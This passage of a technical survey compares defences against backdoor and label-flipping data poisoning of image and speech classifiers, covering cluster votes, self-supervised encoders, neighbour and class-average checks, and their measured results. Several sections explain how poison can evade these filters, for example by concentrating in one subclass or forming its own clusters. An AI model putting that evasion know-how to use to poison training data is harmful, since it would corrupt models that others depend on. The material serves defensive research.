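The jump from 0.546 to 0.967 could have causes other than the false labels, because DINOv2 also has a different architecture and different training data, and its vectors contain 384 numbers instead of 64. The network trained on true labels differs from the poisoned one only in its labels. It has the same architecture, images, vector length and training procedure, and the check works almost perfectly with its vectors. The poisoned network therefore fails because it has learned to fit the false labels, not because a small classifier is a poor tool for finding them. Dey and Islam use the clean-label network only as a control, since a defender who had the true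 labels would have nothing to filter.

An AUROC of 0.967 is less impressive in practice than it sounds. With 48,500 clean images, it means that about 1,600 clean images rank above the average poisoned one, which is more than the number of poisoned images in the dataset. Average precision better reflects how many clean images are mixed in with the poisoned ones near the top of the ranking. For each poisoned sample, it takes the share of poisoned samples among those ranked at least as suspicious, then averages these shares. The result is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.03 for a random one here.

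Dey and Islam report this measure for the neighbour check and for a check that compares each image with the average vector of every class:

| Network | Neighbour check, truck to deer | Neighbour check, dog to cat | Class-average check, truck to deer | Class-average check, dog to cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, poisoned labels | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| Smaller DINOv2 | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
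| Larger DINOv2 | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| Classifier, true labels | 0.97 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For dogs and cats, both checks are nearly useless on the poisoned network's vectors, and both improve greatly with either encoder. The larger encoder helps most on this harder pair. With the smaller one, at least half of the neighbours are cats for 265 of the 5,000 dog images, so an attacker could relabel those images as cats without the neighbour check flagging them. There are no such images for trucks and deer.

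Dey and Islam did not test a cluster vote, but it is reasonable to infer that their result applies to one, because the vote also compares a sample's label with the labels of nearby samples. If the poisoned dogs have moved among images labelled "cat", their labels will match those around them, and neither method will flag them. The size of the effect may differ between the two methods. The result does not extend to filters that look for unusual groups without comparing labels, such as activation clustering, which did worse on frozen features.

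The evidence comes from one dataset, one classifier architecture and one trigger. Dey and Islam also tried a small patch as the trigger, but they drew no conclusions from that test because the attack succeeded only 32.4% of the time.

### Learning from the suspect data without labels

Dey and Islam did not include a self-supervised network trained on the poisoned dataset itself, as in the speech study. Three defences for images use such a network, and all of them train it with SimCLR. Like DINO, SimCLR makes altered copies of each image and learns to give them similar vectors. It has no teacher, and avoids giving every image the same vector by pushing different images apart. For a copy with vector $z_i$ whose partner from the same image is $z_j$, it minimises

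$$-\log \frac{\exp(z_i \cdot z_j / T)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(z_i \cdot z_k / T)},$$

where the sum runs over all other copies in the batch.

Of the three filters, the one by Wang and colleagues is the closest to a cluster vote. They trained SimCLR on the poisoned images for 1,000 epochs, then set the number of neighbours in each vote to half the number of images in a class. Along with poisoned images, the filter removed about 11% of the clean data. In a test with a patch trigger, the 32 poisoned images it missed were enough for the attack to succeed 68.9% of the time.

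Wang and colleagues therefore added a second step, in which they relabelled an image with its neighbours' label when the neighbours disagreed with the original label by a large enough margin, and put it back into the training set. A triggered stop sign with the label "stop" teaches the classifier to ignore the sticker, which counteracts the poisoned samples that the filter missed. This step lowered the attack success rate to 4.2%. Clean accuracy was 92.4%, compared with 94.2% without a defence. A defender could also relabel samples with their cluster's majority label, but Thebaud and colleagues only discarded samples.

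The same experiment shows that a representation learned without labels can still be a poor basis for filtering. Wang and colleagues replaced SimCLR with an autoencoder, which also learns without labels. The filter still removed about 95% of the poison, but it also removed 78% of the clean data, and clean accuracy fell to 51%. An autoencoder has to preserve details such as background and colour to reconstruct an image, and these details may affect its vectors more than the object in the picture does.

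Huang and colleagues keep the suspicious images but discard their labels. Their *decoupling-based defence* trains a SimCLR network, freezes it, and fits a simple classifier to its representations using all the labels. Since poisoned images lie near their true class, the classifier makes larger errors on their false labels. The defence keeps the labels of the images with the smallest errors and removes the rest. It then trains the whole network on both the labelled and unlabelled images.

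In tests by Wang and colleagues, this defence kept the attack success rate at 1.5% or lower against four triggers. But when they increased the amount of poison with one of these triggers, the attack succeeded almost every time. They suspect the repeated sorting caused this. If the defence accepts a few poisoned images as trustworthy, the network can learn the backdoor from them and accept more in the next round. A cluster vote on fixed vectors does not have this problem, because it does not change the network.

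Sabolić and colleagues replace the vote with a model of how each class's vectors are distributed. Their *generative self-supervised defence* (GSSD) first trains a SimCLR network, then estimates a density $p_c(z)$ for every class $c$, which is high where that class has many vectors. A class that contains poisoned samples from other classes gives unusually high densities to foreign images, and this identifies the target class. For each sample in that class, with label $y$, GSSD computes

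$$\frac{p_y(z)}{\max_{c \neq y} p_c(z)}.$$

An ordinary poisoned sample has a low ratio, because it fits its true class better than its label. GSSD gives the most suspicious 15% of the target class new labels, normally keeps the least suspicious 30%, and leaves out the rest. It trains a classifier on the kept data and then briefly on the relabeled samples. Unlike the cluster vote, GSSD has a separate test for samples that fit none of the other classes, so it can also catch poisoned samples whose trigger pushes them into a group of their own.

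On CIFAR-10, GSSD reduced the average attack success rate over seven attacks to 0.48%, with an average clean accuracy of 92.6%. The decoupling-based defence kept the rate below 2% for six of the attacks but failed against the seventh, which Qi and colleagues had designed to make poisoned and clean samples hard to separate. With only 50 poisoned images, GSSD did not find the target class and left the attack success rate at 99.06%, while the decoupling-based defence reduced it to 2.45%. The speech filter failed similarly when it removed samples from only one class and chose the wrong one.

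Sabolić and colleagues also ran GSSD with vectors from all three kinds of network. Their frozen encoder was CLIP, which had learned from images and their captions. The table gives the attack success rate after the defence, with clean accuracy in brackets:

| Source of the vectors | Small patch | Blended picture | Slight warping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on the suspect labels | 6.00% (75.1%) | 76.40% (76.7%) | 0.42% (92.4%) |
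| SimCLR trained on the suspect images | 0.14% (91.7%) | 0.77% (92.2%) | 1.35% (93.7%) |
| Frozen CLIP encoder | 0.10% (91.1%) | 0.88% (93.0%) | 0.81% (94.0%) |

SimCLR and CLIP gave similar results, even though the CLIP network was larger and had never trained on the suspect images. The classifier's vectors were much worse against two triggers but worked well against warping. This comparison used triggers in the images, while Dey and Islam's used false labels alone. Together they are fairly strong evidence against clustering the vectors of a classifier trained on suspect labels, although neither study used a cluster vote.

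### Computing time

A frozen encoder is usually the fastest option because it processes each sample only once. In the table below, one training run is the time needed to train the final classifier. The total includes computing the vectors and training that classifier, but not clustering. Dey and Islam measured the first three rows. The SimCLR rows use stage times that Sabolić and colleagues reported on different hardware, so only large differences between the two groups are meaningful.

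| Source of the vectors | Time to obtain them | Total, in training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller DINOv2, CIFAR-10 | 278 s | 1.08 |
| Larger DINOv2, CIFAR-10 | 1,190 s | 1.35 |
| Classifier trained on the suspect labels, CIFAR-10 | 3,372 s | 2.00 |
| SimCLR for 100 epochs, CIFAR-10 | 2,172 s | 1.74 |
| SimCLR for 100 epochs, 30 ImageNet classes | 11,940 s | 4.58 |

The defender has to train the classifier twice, once on the poisoned data before filtering and again afterwards. SimCLR takes slightly less time to train on small images but much more on large ones. Its training time also depends on the number of epochs. Wang and colleagues used ten times as many as Sabolić and colleagues, who saw no substantial effect on performance when they cut the number from 1,000 to 100.

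Training a large network with DINO from scratch can take far more computation. Caron and colleagues used two servers with eight graphics processors each for three days to train on ImageNet. With any of these networks, the defender can save the vectors and reuse them when trying different numbers of clusters.

### Unfamiliar data

DINOv2 already separates the CIFAR-10 classes well, and Dey and Islam say this is the first limitation they would raise. A neighbour vote on its vectors classifies 96.3% of the images correctly without further training. The encoder has never used the suspect labels, but it learned from web images that resemble CIFAR-10. Dey and Islam did not test medical scans, satellite images or industrial inspection photographs, where samples of the same class may not lie close together. The comparison with CLIP also uses CIFAR-10, so it does not show how well either encoder separates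 classes in those kinds of images.

A self-supervised network can be trained on the suspect data itself, so the defender doesn't have to rely on images someone else chose. It may not need a very large dataset, since GSSD kept the attack success rate below 0.5% with only 9,000 training photographs of faces. For medical scans, however, the defender would have to choose suitable alterations to create the views, because a contrast change that is harmless in a photograph might hide a sign of disease.

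Before filtering, a defender can measure the share of samples that have the same label as most of their neighbours in the encoder's representation space. If most labels in the dataset are correct, a low share suggests that the encoder does not group the classes well and that majority-label filtering would discard too much clean data. A high share is less informative, because poisoned samples that form their own cluster also agree with their neighbours.

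## Setting the number of clusters and the voting rule

Once a defender has chosen an encoder, the number of clusters, $K$, and the rule for picking each cluster's winning label determine which samples the cluster vote discards. Thebaud and colleagues tried many values of $K$ but only one voting rule. The arguments for other rules are based on calculation and on work with ordinary labelling errors.

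### How k-means works

K-means looks for $K$ centres $\mu_1, \ldots, \mu_K$, and for an assignment $c(i)$ of each vector $z_i$ to one of them, that make the total squared distance small:

$$J = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert z_i - \mu_{c(i)} \rVert^2.$$

K-means alternates between two steps, neither of which can increase $J$. The first assigns each vector to its nearest centre. The second moves each centre to the average of its assigned vectors, which is the point with the smallest total squared distance to them.

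K-means can still stop at a poor solution. Suppose two stop signs have vectors (0, 0) and (0, 1), and two speed-limit signs have vectors (4, 0) and (4, 1). With $K = 2$, centres at (0, 0.5) and (4, 0.5) separate the classes and give $J = 1$. But if k-means starts with centres at (2, 0) and (2, 1), each cluster gets one sign of each kind, so both votes are ties. Neither step then changes anything, and k-means stops with $J = 16$.

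According to *2.3. Clustering* in the guide to the Python library scikit-learn, people often run k-means several times from different starting centres. They can also use k-means++, which generally places the starting centres far apart. The defender can keep the run with the lowest $J$, but can't choose $K$ this way, because the lowest possible $J$ falls as $K$ rises and reaches zero when every sample has its own cluster.

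With a large $K$, some clusters may lose all their vectors. DeepCluster, which trains an image network to predict k-means assignments, moves an empty cluster's centre next to the centre of a randomly chosen non-empty cluster and divides that cluster's vectors between the two (Caron, Bojanowski and colleagues, 2018, *Deep Clustering for Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features*).

### Preparing the vectors

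Long vectors can dominate $J$ even when their length has nothing to do with the class. Normalising divides each vector by its length. For two normalised vectors $u$ and $v$ at an angle $\theta$,

$$\lVert u - v \rVert^2 = 2 - 2\cos\theta,$$

so k-means then compares only their directions.

A second problem is that distances between samples become more alike as dimensions are added, which makes near and far neighbours hard to tell apart, according to *Advantages of k-means*, a page from Google's machine-learning course. A common remedy is principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps only the directions along which the vectors vary most. PCA also makes clustering faster, according to scikit-learn.

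Some people also whiten the remaining components, rescaling them so that each has the same variance. *Unsupervised machine learning via transfer learning and k-means clustering to classify materials* (2020) measured the effect on images of materials. Without whitening, accuracy reached about 96% with 10 components and stayed there as the number rose to 1,800. With whitening, it reached 99.6% at 50 components and then dropped sharply. K-means was also more likely to stop at a poor solution with whitening.

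Those images contained no poison, and whitening could help an attacker when the data is poisoned. Suppose a trigger moves 6.3% of the samples a distance $d$ along a direction in which nothing else varies. The variance along that direction is $0.063 \times 0.937 \times d^2$, or about $0.059d^2$, so the standard deviation is about $0.24d$. Whitening divides by the standard deviation, which puts the poisoned samples about 4.1 units from the clean ones, however small $d$ was. PCA would normally drop a direction with so little variance, unless the defender keeps too many components. Normalising the vectors and keeping a modest number of unwhitened components looks safer, though this is based on reasoning rather than a test.

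### Why K should far exceed the number of classes

Even with one cluster per class, the obvious choice, k-means may not put each class in its own cluster. It can often reduce $J$ more by splitting a large, varied class than by giving a small one its own centre. Google's course page lists clusters of unequal size and density among the cases that k-means handles badly. The classes in the spoken-commands dataset are very unequal in size, with 53,534 "unknown" recordings and 668 recordings of silence.

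The table shows how many clusters each class would fill if all clusters had the average size:

| $K$ | Average cluster size | Silence | A typical command word | "Unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 7,126 | 0.09 | 0.4 | 7.5 |
| 1,000 | 86 | 8 | 37 | 626 |
| 10,000 | 9 | 78 | 366 | 6,261 |

With 12 clusters, silence and most of the commands might not be the majority label in any cluster, so the filter would delete every sample with those labels. Even silence has enough recordings to be the majority label in several clusters when there are 1,000.

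Classes also contain distinct varieties. The "unknown" class covers 25 different words, and stop signs look different by day and by night. *FGDCC* (2025), a method for classifying plants, uses k-means to split a class into subclasses of images that look alike. With a large $K$, each variety can form its own clusters, so dissimilar samples of one class don't have to share a centre.

Caron and colleagues trained DeepCluster on 1,000 classes of photographs and got their best results with $K = 10,000$ clusters. They judged $K$ by the trained network's performance on another classification task, so their result is only indirect evidence for choosing $K$ for a vote. Thebaud and colleagues found direct evidence that a larger $K$ removes less clean data but also less poison, with a plateau around $K = 1,000$.

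One cluster per class can still work when the classes are equally large. In *Towards Understanding How Self-training Tolerates Data Backdoor Poisoning*, Pal, Wang and colleagues (2023) sorted normalised SimCLR vectors of CIFAR-10 images into ten clusters. They gave every image its cluster's majority label and used these labels to start several further rounds of training. The attack success rate fell from 100% to 0.92%, but accuracy also fell, from 81.65% to 71.95%. Some of the drop in accuracy may come from the later training rather than the small number of clusters.

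A defender can work out a rough minimum for $K$ from the smallest class. If that class has $n_{\min}$ of the $N$ samples and should fill about $m$ clusters, then

$$K \approx \frac{mN}{n_{\min}}.$$

For silence and $m = 5$, this gives $5 \times 85{,}511 / 668$, or about 640.

### When poison can win a cluster

Very small clusters carry the opposite risk, because a few poisoned samples can outvote the clean ones by chance. Suppose a cluster has $n$ samples from the source class and each is poisoned independently with probability $p$. If poison also wins ties, its chance of winning the cluster is

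$$P = \sum_{k=\lceil n/2 \rceil}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}.$$

| Cluster size $n$ | $p = 0.1$ | $p = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|
| 9 (average at $K = 10{,}000$) | 0.0009 | 0.099 |
| 86 (average at $K = 1{,}000$) | $8 \times 10^{-21}$ | 0.00008 |

Even the smallest of these risks at $n = 9$ matters in a large dataset. In the main speech attack, where $p$ is about 0.1, a poisoned recording in a cluster of nine survives if at least four of the other eight are poisoned, which happens 0.5% of the time. About 27 of the 5,407 poisoned recordings would survive, close to the few dozen needed for the attack to work.

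At $K = 1{,}000$, the expected number of poisoned recordings that survive by independent chance is practically zero. But a single vote with 1,000 clusters left about 23 in the training set, and the full procedure left 5,406 when the clap was loud. The surviving recordings must therefore have gathered in the same clusters or landed among genuine recordings of the target class.

An attacker could also cause this by choosing which samples to poison. Each of the 25 "unknown" words has about 2,140 training recordings on average. Poisoning 1,100 recordings of one word would affect only 1.3% of the training set, but if the clusters follow the words, the false label would be the majority in most of that word's clusters. A larger $K$ would not help, and although a smaller one might help by merging the word with others, it would also endanger the small classes.

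### Plurality, majority and ties

Thebaud and colleagues used a plurality vote, in which the most common label wins even if it covers less than half the cluster. If a cluster holds 100 road signs, with 40 labelled "stop", 35 "speed limit" and 25 "yield", a plurality vote keeps the 40 and discards the rest. An absolute-majority rule requires more than half, so no label wins, and the defender has to discard the whole cluster or look at it more closely. The stricter rule makes it harder for poisoned examples to win a mixed cluster, but it doesn't help once they make up more than half of it.

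Ties matter mainly in small clusters. With eight samples and $p = 0.1$, the chance of a four-four tie is 0.46%, about ten times the chance that poisoned samples form a majority. *Learning with Noisy Labels for Robust Point Cloud Segmentation* (2021), which corrects labels in three-dimensional scans, chooses randomly among labels that are tied or nearly tied. That method can overwrite the same label repeatedly during training, so a later update may correct a bad choice. A security filter runs only once, and choosing randomly would keep the poison in half of all two-way ties. Discarding the whole cluster is safer and loses only four clean samples in this example.

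### Reviewing mixed clusters

A cluster's *purity* is the share of its samples that have the winning label. The defender can set a minimum purity, such as 60%, and send clusters below it to a person instead of letting the vote decide. If a tenth of the source class is poisoned and the poison spreads evenly, the affected clusters still have a purity of about 90%, so the vote would still decide them. A cluster that consists almost entirely of poison also has high purity, so the threshold can't catch it.

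Software can also recheck doubtful labels. *Systematic analysis of the impact of label noise correction on ML Fairness* (Oliveira e Silva, Soares and colleagues, 2023) compared six ways of correcting labels that the researchers had deliberately biased. One method, hybrid label noise correction, treats a sample's label as reliable if it matches the label of its k-means cluster, and trains two very different models on the reliable samples. It relabels a doubtful sample only if both models predict the same label. This method gave the best trade-off between fairness and predictive performance. The experiments didn't include an attacker trying to evade it, so the result may not carry over to poisoning.

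### Correcting for class size

In a mixed cluster, a very large class can win the majority vote just because of its size. For example, a cluster might contain 50 "unknown" recordings and 30 recordings of silence. The 30 are 4.5% of the silence class, while the 50 are only 0.09% of the "unknown" class. If the defender divides each count by the size of its class, silence wins the vote instead.

The same correction would weaken the defence against the main speech attack. After poisoning, 8,984 recordings carry the label "left" and 48,127 carry the label "unknown". In a cluster of 86 source-class recordings, the false label would no longer need 43 votes. It would win with 14, because

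$$\frac{14}{8{,}984} > \frac{72}{48{,}127}.$$

At $p = 0.1$, the chance of 14 or more poisoned recordings in such a cluster is about 4.6%, whereas the chance of poison winning an ordinary vote is $8 \times 10^{-21}$. Poisoned recordings would win the vote in around 29 of the 626 source-class clusters. Choosing a larger $K$ protects small classes without giving the attacker this advantage.

### Repeating the clustering

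Samples near the edge of a cluster may be assigned to a different cluster when k-means starts from different centres. The defender can repeat the clustering and discard only the samples whose labels are outvoted in most runs. Suppose a clean borderline sample is outvoted in 30% of runs and a poisoned one in 95%. If five runs were independent, the clean sample would be outvoted in at least three of them with probability 16%, and the poisoned one with probability 99.9%. Real runs use the same vectors and are not independent, so the gain would be smaller.

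The closest tested method is cluster-based correction. *Label noise correction methods* (Nicholson, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) proposed it for ordinary labelling errors. The method clusters the data several times with different values of $K$. Each time, it gives every sample a weight for each label, based on the size and label mix of the sample's cluster. It then assigns each sample the label with the highest total weight. In the comparison by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, it reduced discrimination the most but lowered predictive performance.

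### Naming the clusters by hand

Luo, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Just a little human intelligence feedback!*, replaced the vote with a person's judgement. Their method, LABOR, has four steps:

1. Train a classifier on the suspect data and its labels.
2. Sort the same data, without labels, into as many clusters as there are classes. For images they used MoCo, a self-supervised method related to SimCLR, and for sound, text and network traffic they used k-means.
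3. Have a person inspect a few samples from each cluster and name the class that most of them belong to.
4. Discard every sample for which the classifier's prediction differs from the name of its cluster.

The person names each cluster by its content, not its labels, so poisoned examples can't determine the name by outnumbering clean ones. If a cluster contains only stop signs with stickers, the person still names it "stop", while the backdoored classifier predicts "speed limit".

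Luo and colleagues suggest inspecting 5 to 10 samples from a small or uniform cluster and 15 to 20 from a large or varied one. For CIFAR-10, with ten clusters, that is at most 200 of 50,000 images. If 80% of a cluster belongs to one class, the binomial formula gives a 99.6% chance that this class holds an absolute majority among 15 inspected samples. The chance that all ten clusters are assigned the right class is then about 96%. If one is assigned the wrong class, the filter would discard most of that cluster. The method also depends on having few clusters, since inspecting 15 samples from each of 1,000 clusters would take 15,000 inspections.

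The table gives some of the results. In the all-to-all attack, the poisoned images of each class carry the label of the next class.

| Dataset and attack | Poisoned samples | Samples removed | Attack success, before and after | Clean accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, patch | 500 | 5,253 | 99.67%, 11.70% | 93.01%, 92.70% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits), patch | 600 | 6,128 | 99.96%, 10.27% | 99.78%, 99.10% |
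| CIFAR-10, all-to-all | 5,000 | 4,732 | 61.84%, 9.61% | 93.87%, 93.28% |
| 200 ImageNet classes, faint noise | 10,000 | 28,579 | 93.27%, 12.35% | 85.07%, 83.69% |
| Spoken digits, background noise | 1,000 | 1,473 | 99.16%, 10.35% | 86.43%, 86.27% |
| Film reviews, inserted words | 250 | 576 | 92.59%, 7.83% | 90.26%, 88.57% |

Attack success fell sharply in every case, with little loss of accuracy, but some of the counts are hard to reconcile. For MNIST, Luo and colleagues report a clustering accuracy of 82.5%, which would put about 10,500 of the 60,000 images in the wrong cluster. A classifier with 99.8% accuracy should give nearly all of those images labels that differ from their cluster names, yet the filter removed only 6,128 images. In the all-to-all attack, it removed 268 fewer images than were poisoned, so at least that many poisoned images remained.

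With ten classes, an attack success rate near 10% could come from triggered test images that already belong to the target class. Luo and colleagues describe this rate as close to random guessing, but a classifier with 93% accuracy isn't guessing. Target-class images can't explain the 12.35% rate on ImageNet, where they make up only 0.5% of the test images, so some of the backdoor probably survived there.

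They also tested whether better clustering helps. Replacing MoCo with k-means on CIFAR-10 lowered clustering accuracy from 82.5% to 75.6% and raised the number of removed images from 5,253 to 5,863. The attack success rate rose from 11.70% to 12.89%, a difference within the reported margins of error.

### Checks that need no knowledge of the poison

A defender can check how the vote behaved using only the labels and clusters. Under a plurality vote, the average purity weighted by cluster size equals the share of data that the vote keeps, so it adds no new information. The spread of purity across clusters is more useful. A few very mixed clusters suggest that the encoder can't separate some classes, while a similar drop in purity across all of one class's clusters is consistent with evenly spread poison.

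Clusters can have high purity by chance, so the defender needs a baseline. On the speech data, randomly shuffling the labels would still give an average purity of at least 63%, because 63% of the recordings are "unknown". Chance has a larger effect in very small clusters, and a cluster of one always has a purity of 100%. The defender can measure the baseline by shuffling the labels while keeping the clusters fixed, then check how far the real purity exceeds it.

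Caron and colleagues used normalised mutual information (NMI) to compare two groupings $A$ and $B$ of the same data:

$$\text{NMI}(A; B) = \frac{I(A; B)}{\sqrt{H(A)\, H(B)}}.$$

Here $I$ measures how much knowing one grouping tells us about the other, and $H$ measures how varied each grouping is. NMI is 0 for independent groupings and 1 for identical ones. It is a poor way to compare clusters with labels when $K$ is large. On the speech dataset, 1,000 equal-sized clusters that each contained a single class would score only about 0.47. NMI works better for comparing two runs with the same $K$, where a low score means the clusters depend heavily on the starting centres.

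Counting the samples removed from each class can reveal a large attack. Thebaud and colleagues report that 66% of the samples removed in the main attack were labelled "left", although their removal rates imply about 57%. By the same rates, the filter removed 62% of all samples labelled "left" and about 5.5% of the rest. If a class disappears almost completely, $K$ may instead be too small for that class to be the most common label in any cluster.

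Smaller attacks are harder to detect from removal rates. In the attack from class 3, with about 313 poisoned samples, the filter would have removed roughly 13% of the samples labelled "left". Without any attack, it removed about 11% of the command words and silence on average, assuming the class with the most removals was "unknown". A table that counts discarded samples by their own label and their cluster's winning label should be more sensitive. About 312 of the discarded "left" samples should come from clusters where class 3 won the vote, more than the 210 or so genuine "left" recordings that the filter removed from all clusters combined in the main attack.

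The defender can also repeat the vote with half and twice as many clusters. Samples rejected by the vote every time are more suspect than those rejected only once. If the number of samples removed changes greatly between nearby values of $K$, the defender should examine the affected classes before trusting any one setting.

None of these checks would reliably catch poison that fills its own clusters. When the clap was loud, the filter discarded 5.46% of the training set, almost the same as the 5.45% it discarded without an attack. Listening to a sample of clusters might reveal the problem. If the clusters were of average size, the loud claps would fill about 63 of them and genuine "left" recordings about 42. A defender who listened to a few recordings from each of five random "left" clusters would then have a 99% chance of reaching at least one full of claps. Checking five clusters for each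 of the twelve classes would require sampling only 60 clusters.

*Defending Against Patch-based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* automates a similar search for images. The method tests a few random images from each cluster for a suspicious patch and scores the cluster by its most suspicious image. It then drops the lowest-scoring clusters from the search before the next round, so most of the images it tests come from clusters where poison is concentrated.

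## Checking labels against neighbours, class averages and model predictions

In a cluster vote, whether a sample is kept depends on where k-means draws the cluster boundaries. Other filters check a sample's label against its nearest neighbours, the average of each class, or a classifier's prediction. The ten road-sign photographs used earlier show where these methods agree and differ. The cluster vote discarded sample 5, a stop sign with a sticker, mislabelled "speed limit", and sample 10, a correctly labelled stop sign bleached by the sun.

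### Nearest neighbours

The simplest check measures the share of a sample's $k$ nearest neighbours that have a different label:

$$d(i) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{j \in N_k(i)} \mathbf{1}[y_j \neq y_i].$$

Here $y_i$ is the sample's label, $N_k(i)$ is the set of its neighbours, and the bracket equals 1 when two labels differ and 0 when they match. With $k = 3$, the neighbours of sample 5 are all labelled "stop" and those of sample 10 are all labelled "speed limit", so both score 1. No other sample scores above 1/3. The check therefore discards the same two photographs as the cluster vote.

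*Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (Peri, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) uses this kind of vote against attacks that have no trigger. The attacker wants the model to misclassify one particular photograph, for example to label an airplane as a frog. In the *feature collision* attack, the attacker slightly alters pictures of frogs until a neural network gives them almost the same vector as the airplane. The pictures still look like frogs and have the label "frog", but their vectors lie among those of airplanes, so most of their neighbours have the label "airplane". In the *convex polytope* attack, the vectors of the altered pictures surround the airplane's vector rather than nearly matching it.

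Peri and colleagues took the vectors from the layer before the output of a network trained only on clean CIFAR-10 images. They tested sets of poisoned images that had worked against an undefended model:

| Attack | $k$ | Poison removed | Clean data removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision, 16 sets of 50 images | 5,000 | 799 of 800 | 0.6% |
| Convex polytope, 102 sets of 5 images | 50 | 510 of 510 | 4.3% |

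None of the attacks succeeded after filtering. These results support the claim of over 99% detection only for a defender who already has a network trained on clean data from the same source.

A cluster vote might do worse than a neighbour vote against feature collision. The 50 poisoned images gather around one point, and with 1,000 clusters the average CIFAR-10 cluster also holds 50 images, so the poisoned images could make up most of a cluster and decide its majority label. A neighbour vote with $k = 5{,}000$ counts far more images than the 50 poisoned ones.

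The first rule that Peri and colleagues give is to make $k$ more than twice the number of poisoned samples, because with a smaller $k$ a tight group of poisoned samples can fill its own neighbourhood. Defenders don't know that number, so Peri and colleagues recommend setting $k$ to between one and two times the size of the largest class. If $k$ is too large, the neighbourhood includes so many samples of other classes that the vote discards clean data.

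The rule would not have made the speech filter work against the loud handclap. If all the poisoned recordings lie together, $k$ has to exceed 10,814, which is more than twice the number of recordings of any command word. Most neighbours of any command recording would then be recordings of other words, so the vote would discard almost all the command recordings.

For classes of unequal size, Peri and colleagues recommend copying the samples of each smaller class until it matches the largest. In their tests, the defence began to fail when the class surrounding the poison had less than 70% as many images as the others, and copying the samples made it work again. In the main speech attack, however, copying would raise the poison's average share of the votes around source-class recordings from 10% to about 38%. Correcting for class size in a cluster vote would also help the poison in that attack.

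Dey and Islam used a much smaller neighbourhood, $k = 20$, on frozen DINOv2 vectors against FLIP, the attack that plants a backdoor using only false labels. Deleting every image with $d(i) > 0.5$ caught 91.3% of the poison in the truck-to-deer attack and 67.7% in the harder dog-to-cat attack. With 20 neighbours, the score can take only 21 values. On truck-to-deer, 396 images tied for the highest value, so a defender who wants to remove fewer has no basis for choosing among them. Average precision on that attack peaked at $k = 200$, but finding the peak requires knowing which labels are false. Dey and Islam tried three rules for choosing $k$ without that knowledge, and none worked best on both attacks.

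### Relabelling instead of deleting

*Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu, 2018) proposes keeping every sample and changing the suspicious labels. A sample takes the most common label among its $k$ nearest neighbours if the share of them with that label is at least $\eta$, and otherwise keeps its own. With $k = 3$ and $\eta = 0.5$, sample 5 is correctly changed to "stop", but sample 10 is wrongly changed to "speed limit". The cluster vote would only have removed sample 10, whereas relabelling adds a new error to the training set.

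Paudice and colleagues tested the method on three two-class tasks: tumour diagnosis, spam detection, and telling handwritten 1s from 7s. Each training set had only 100 samples, and the attacker chose the label flips that most damaged a linear classifier. With 20% of the labels flipped, the classifier's error rose to 2.8 times its normal level on tumours, 6.0 times on digits and 4.5 times on spam. Relabelling brought the error close to normal on all three tasks, though it remained slightly higher on the digits. Without an attack, relabelling made the classifier slightly worse.

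A larger $k$ helped when there was a lot of poison and slightly reduced accuracy otherwise. A higher $\eta$ weakened the defence because it changed fewer labels. Paudice and colleagues chose $k$ using 100 trusted samples that the attacker couldn't alter, as many as the training set contained. The cluster vote doesn't need trusted samples.

### Class averages

A third check compares a sample with the average of every class. Dey and Islam first scale each vector $f_i$ to length 1. They then compute $\mu_c$, the average of the vectors labelled $c$, again scaled to length 1. The *prototype margin* is

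$$p(i) = \max_c\, (f_i \cdot \mu_c) - f_i \cdot \mu_{y_i},$$

the similarity to the best-matching class minus the similarity to the assigned one. It is zero when the assigned class fits best, as it did for about 92% of the images in both FLIP attacks.

False labels pull the averages towards the wrong samples. The *trimmed* version reduces this effect by dropping the 20% of each class that lies furthest from its average and computing the average once more. On the road signs, each class has five labelled samples, so trimming drops one from each, and these happen to be samples 5 and 10:

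| Sample | Margin | Margin after trimming |
|---|---|---|
| 5, stop sign with sticker, labelled "speed limit" | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| 10, bleached stop sign, labelled "stop" | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| All others | 0 | 0 |

The check again flags the same two photographs. Dey and Islam found that trimming raised average precision on frozen vectors from 0.97 to 0.98 for truck-to-deer and from 0.67 to 0.73 for dog-to-cat. They tried only one value, 20%.

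The two methods give different answers in the earlier case where four more stickered stop signs join sample 5 and outnumber the correctly labelled signs in cluster A. The class averages still place the poisoned signs closer to "stop", with a margin of 0.09, and the four correctly labelled signs score zero. Trimming does harm here because five of the nine samples labelled "speed limit" are poisoned, so the samples furthest from the class average are genuine speed-limit signs. If trimming drops two of them, the poisoned signs' margin falls to 0.03. The same could happen in the main speech attack, where poison also makes up most of the target class.

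Comparing samples with other classes matters. Peri and colleagues also tested a filter that skips this comparison and removes the samples furthest from their own class's average. It caught only 395 of the 800 feature-collision images.

A single average describes a class well only if the samples in that class form one compact group. The "unknown" class in the speech data contains varied words, so its average may not resemble any of them. Many correctly labelled recordings could then lie closer to the average of a command class, and the check would flag them. A cluster vote with a large $K$ avoids this problem.

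### Training loss

A defender can also train a classifier on the suspect data and remove the samples with the highest loss, which are those whose labels the classifier fits worst. The usual loss is the cross-entropy $-\log \hat{p}(y_i \mid x_i)$, where $\hat{p}(y_i \mid x_i)$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the sample's label.

Dey and Islam measured how many clean images each method must delete to catch 90% of FLIP's false labels:

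| Method | Truck to deer | Dog to cat |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of the classifier trained on the poisoned labels | 14,382 | 29,393 |
| Trimmed class averages on frozen DINOv2 vectors | 69 | 2,082 |

The loss filter would remove 30% of the clean data in the first attack and 61% in the second. But this comparison changes both the test and the network. On the poisoned classifier's vectors, the loss ranks false labels better than either neighbours or class averages, with an average precision of 0.36 on truck-to-deer against 0.26 and 0.27. Much of the gap between 14,382 and 69 therefore comes from the encoder. Finding the exact 90% cut also requires knowing which examples are poisoned, so the figures are useful for comparing methods but don't predict how much clean data a defender would lose.

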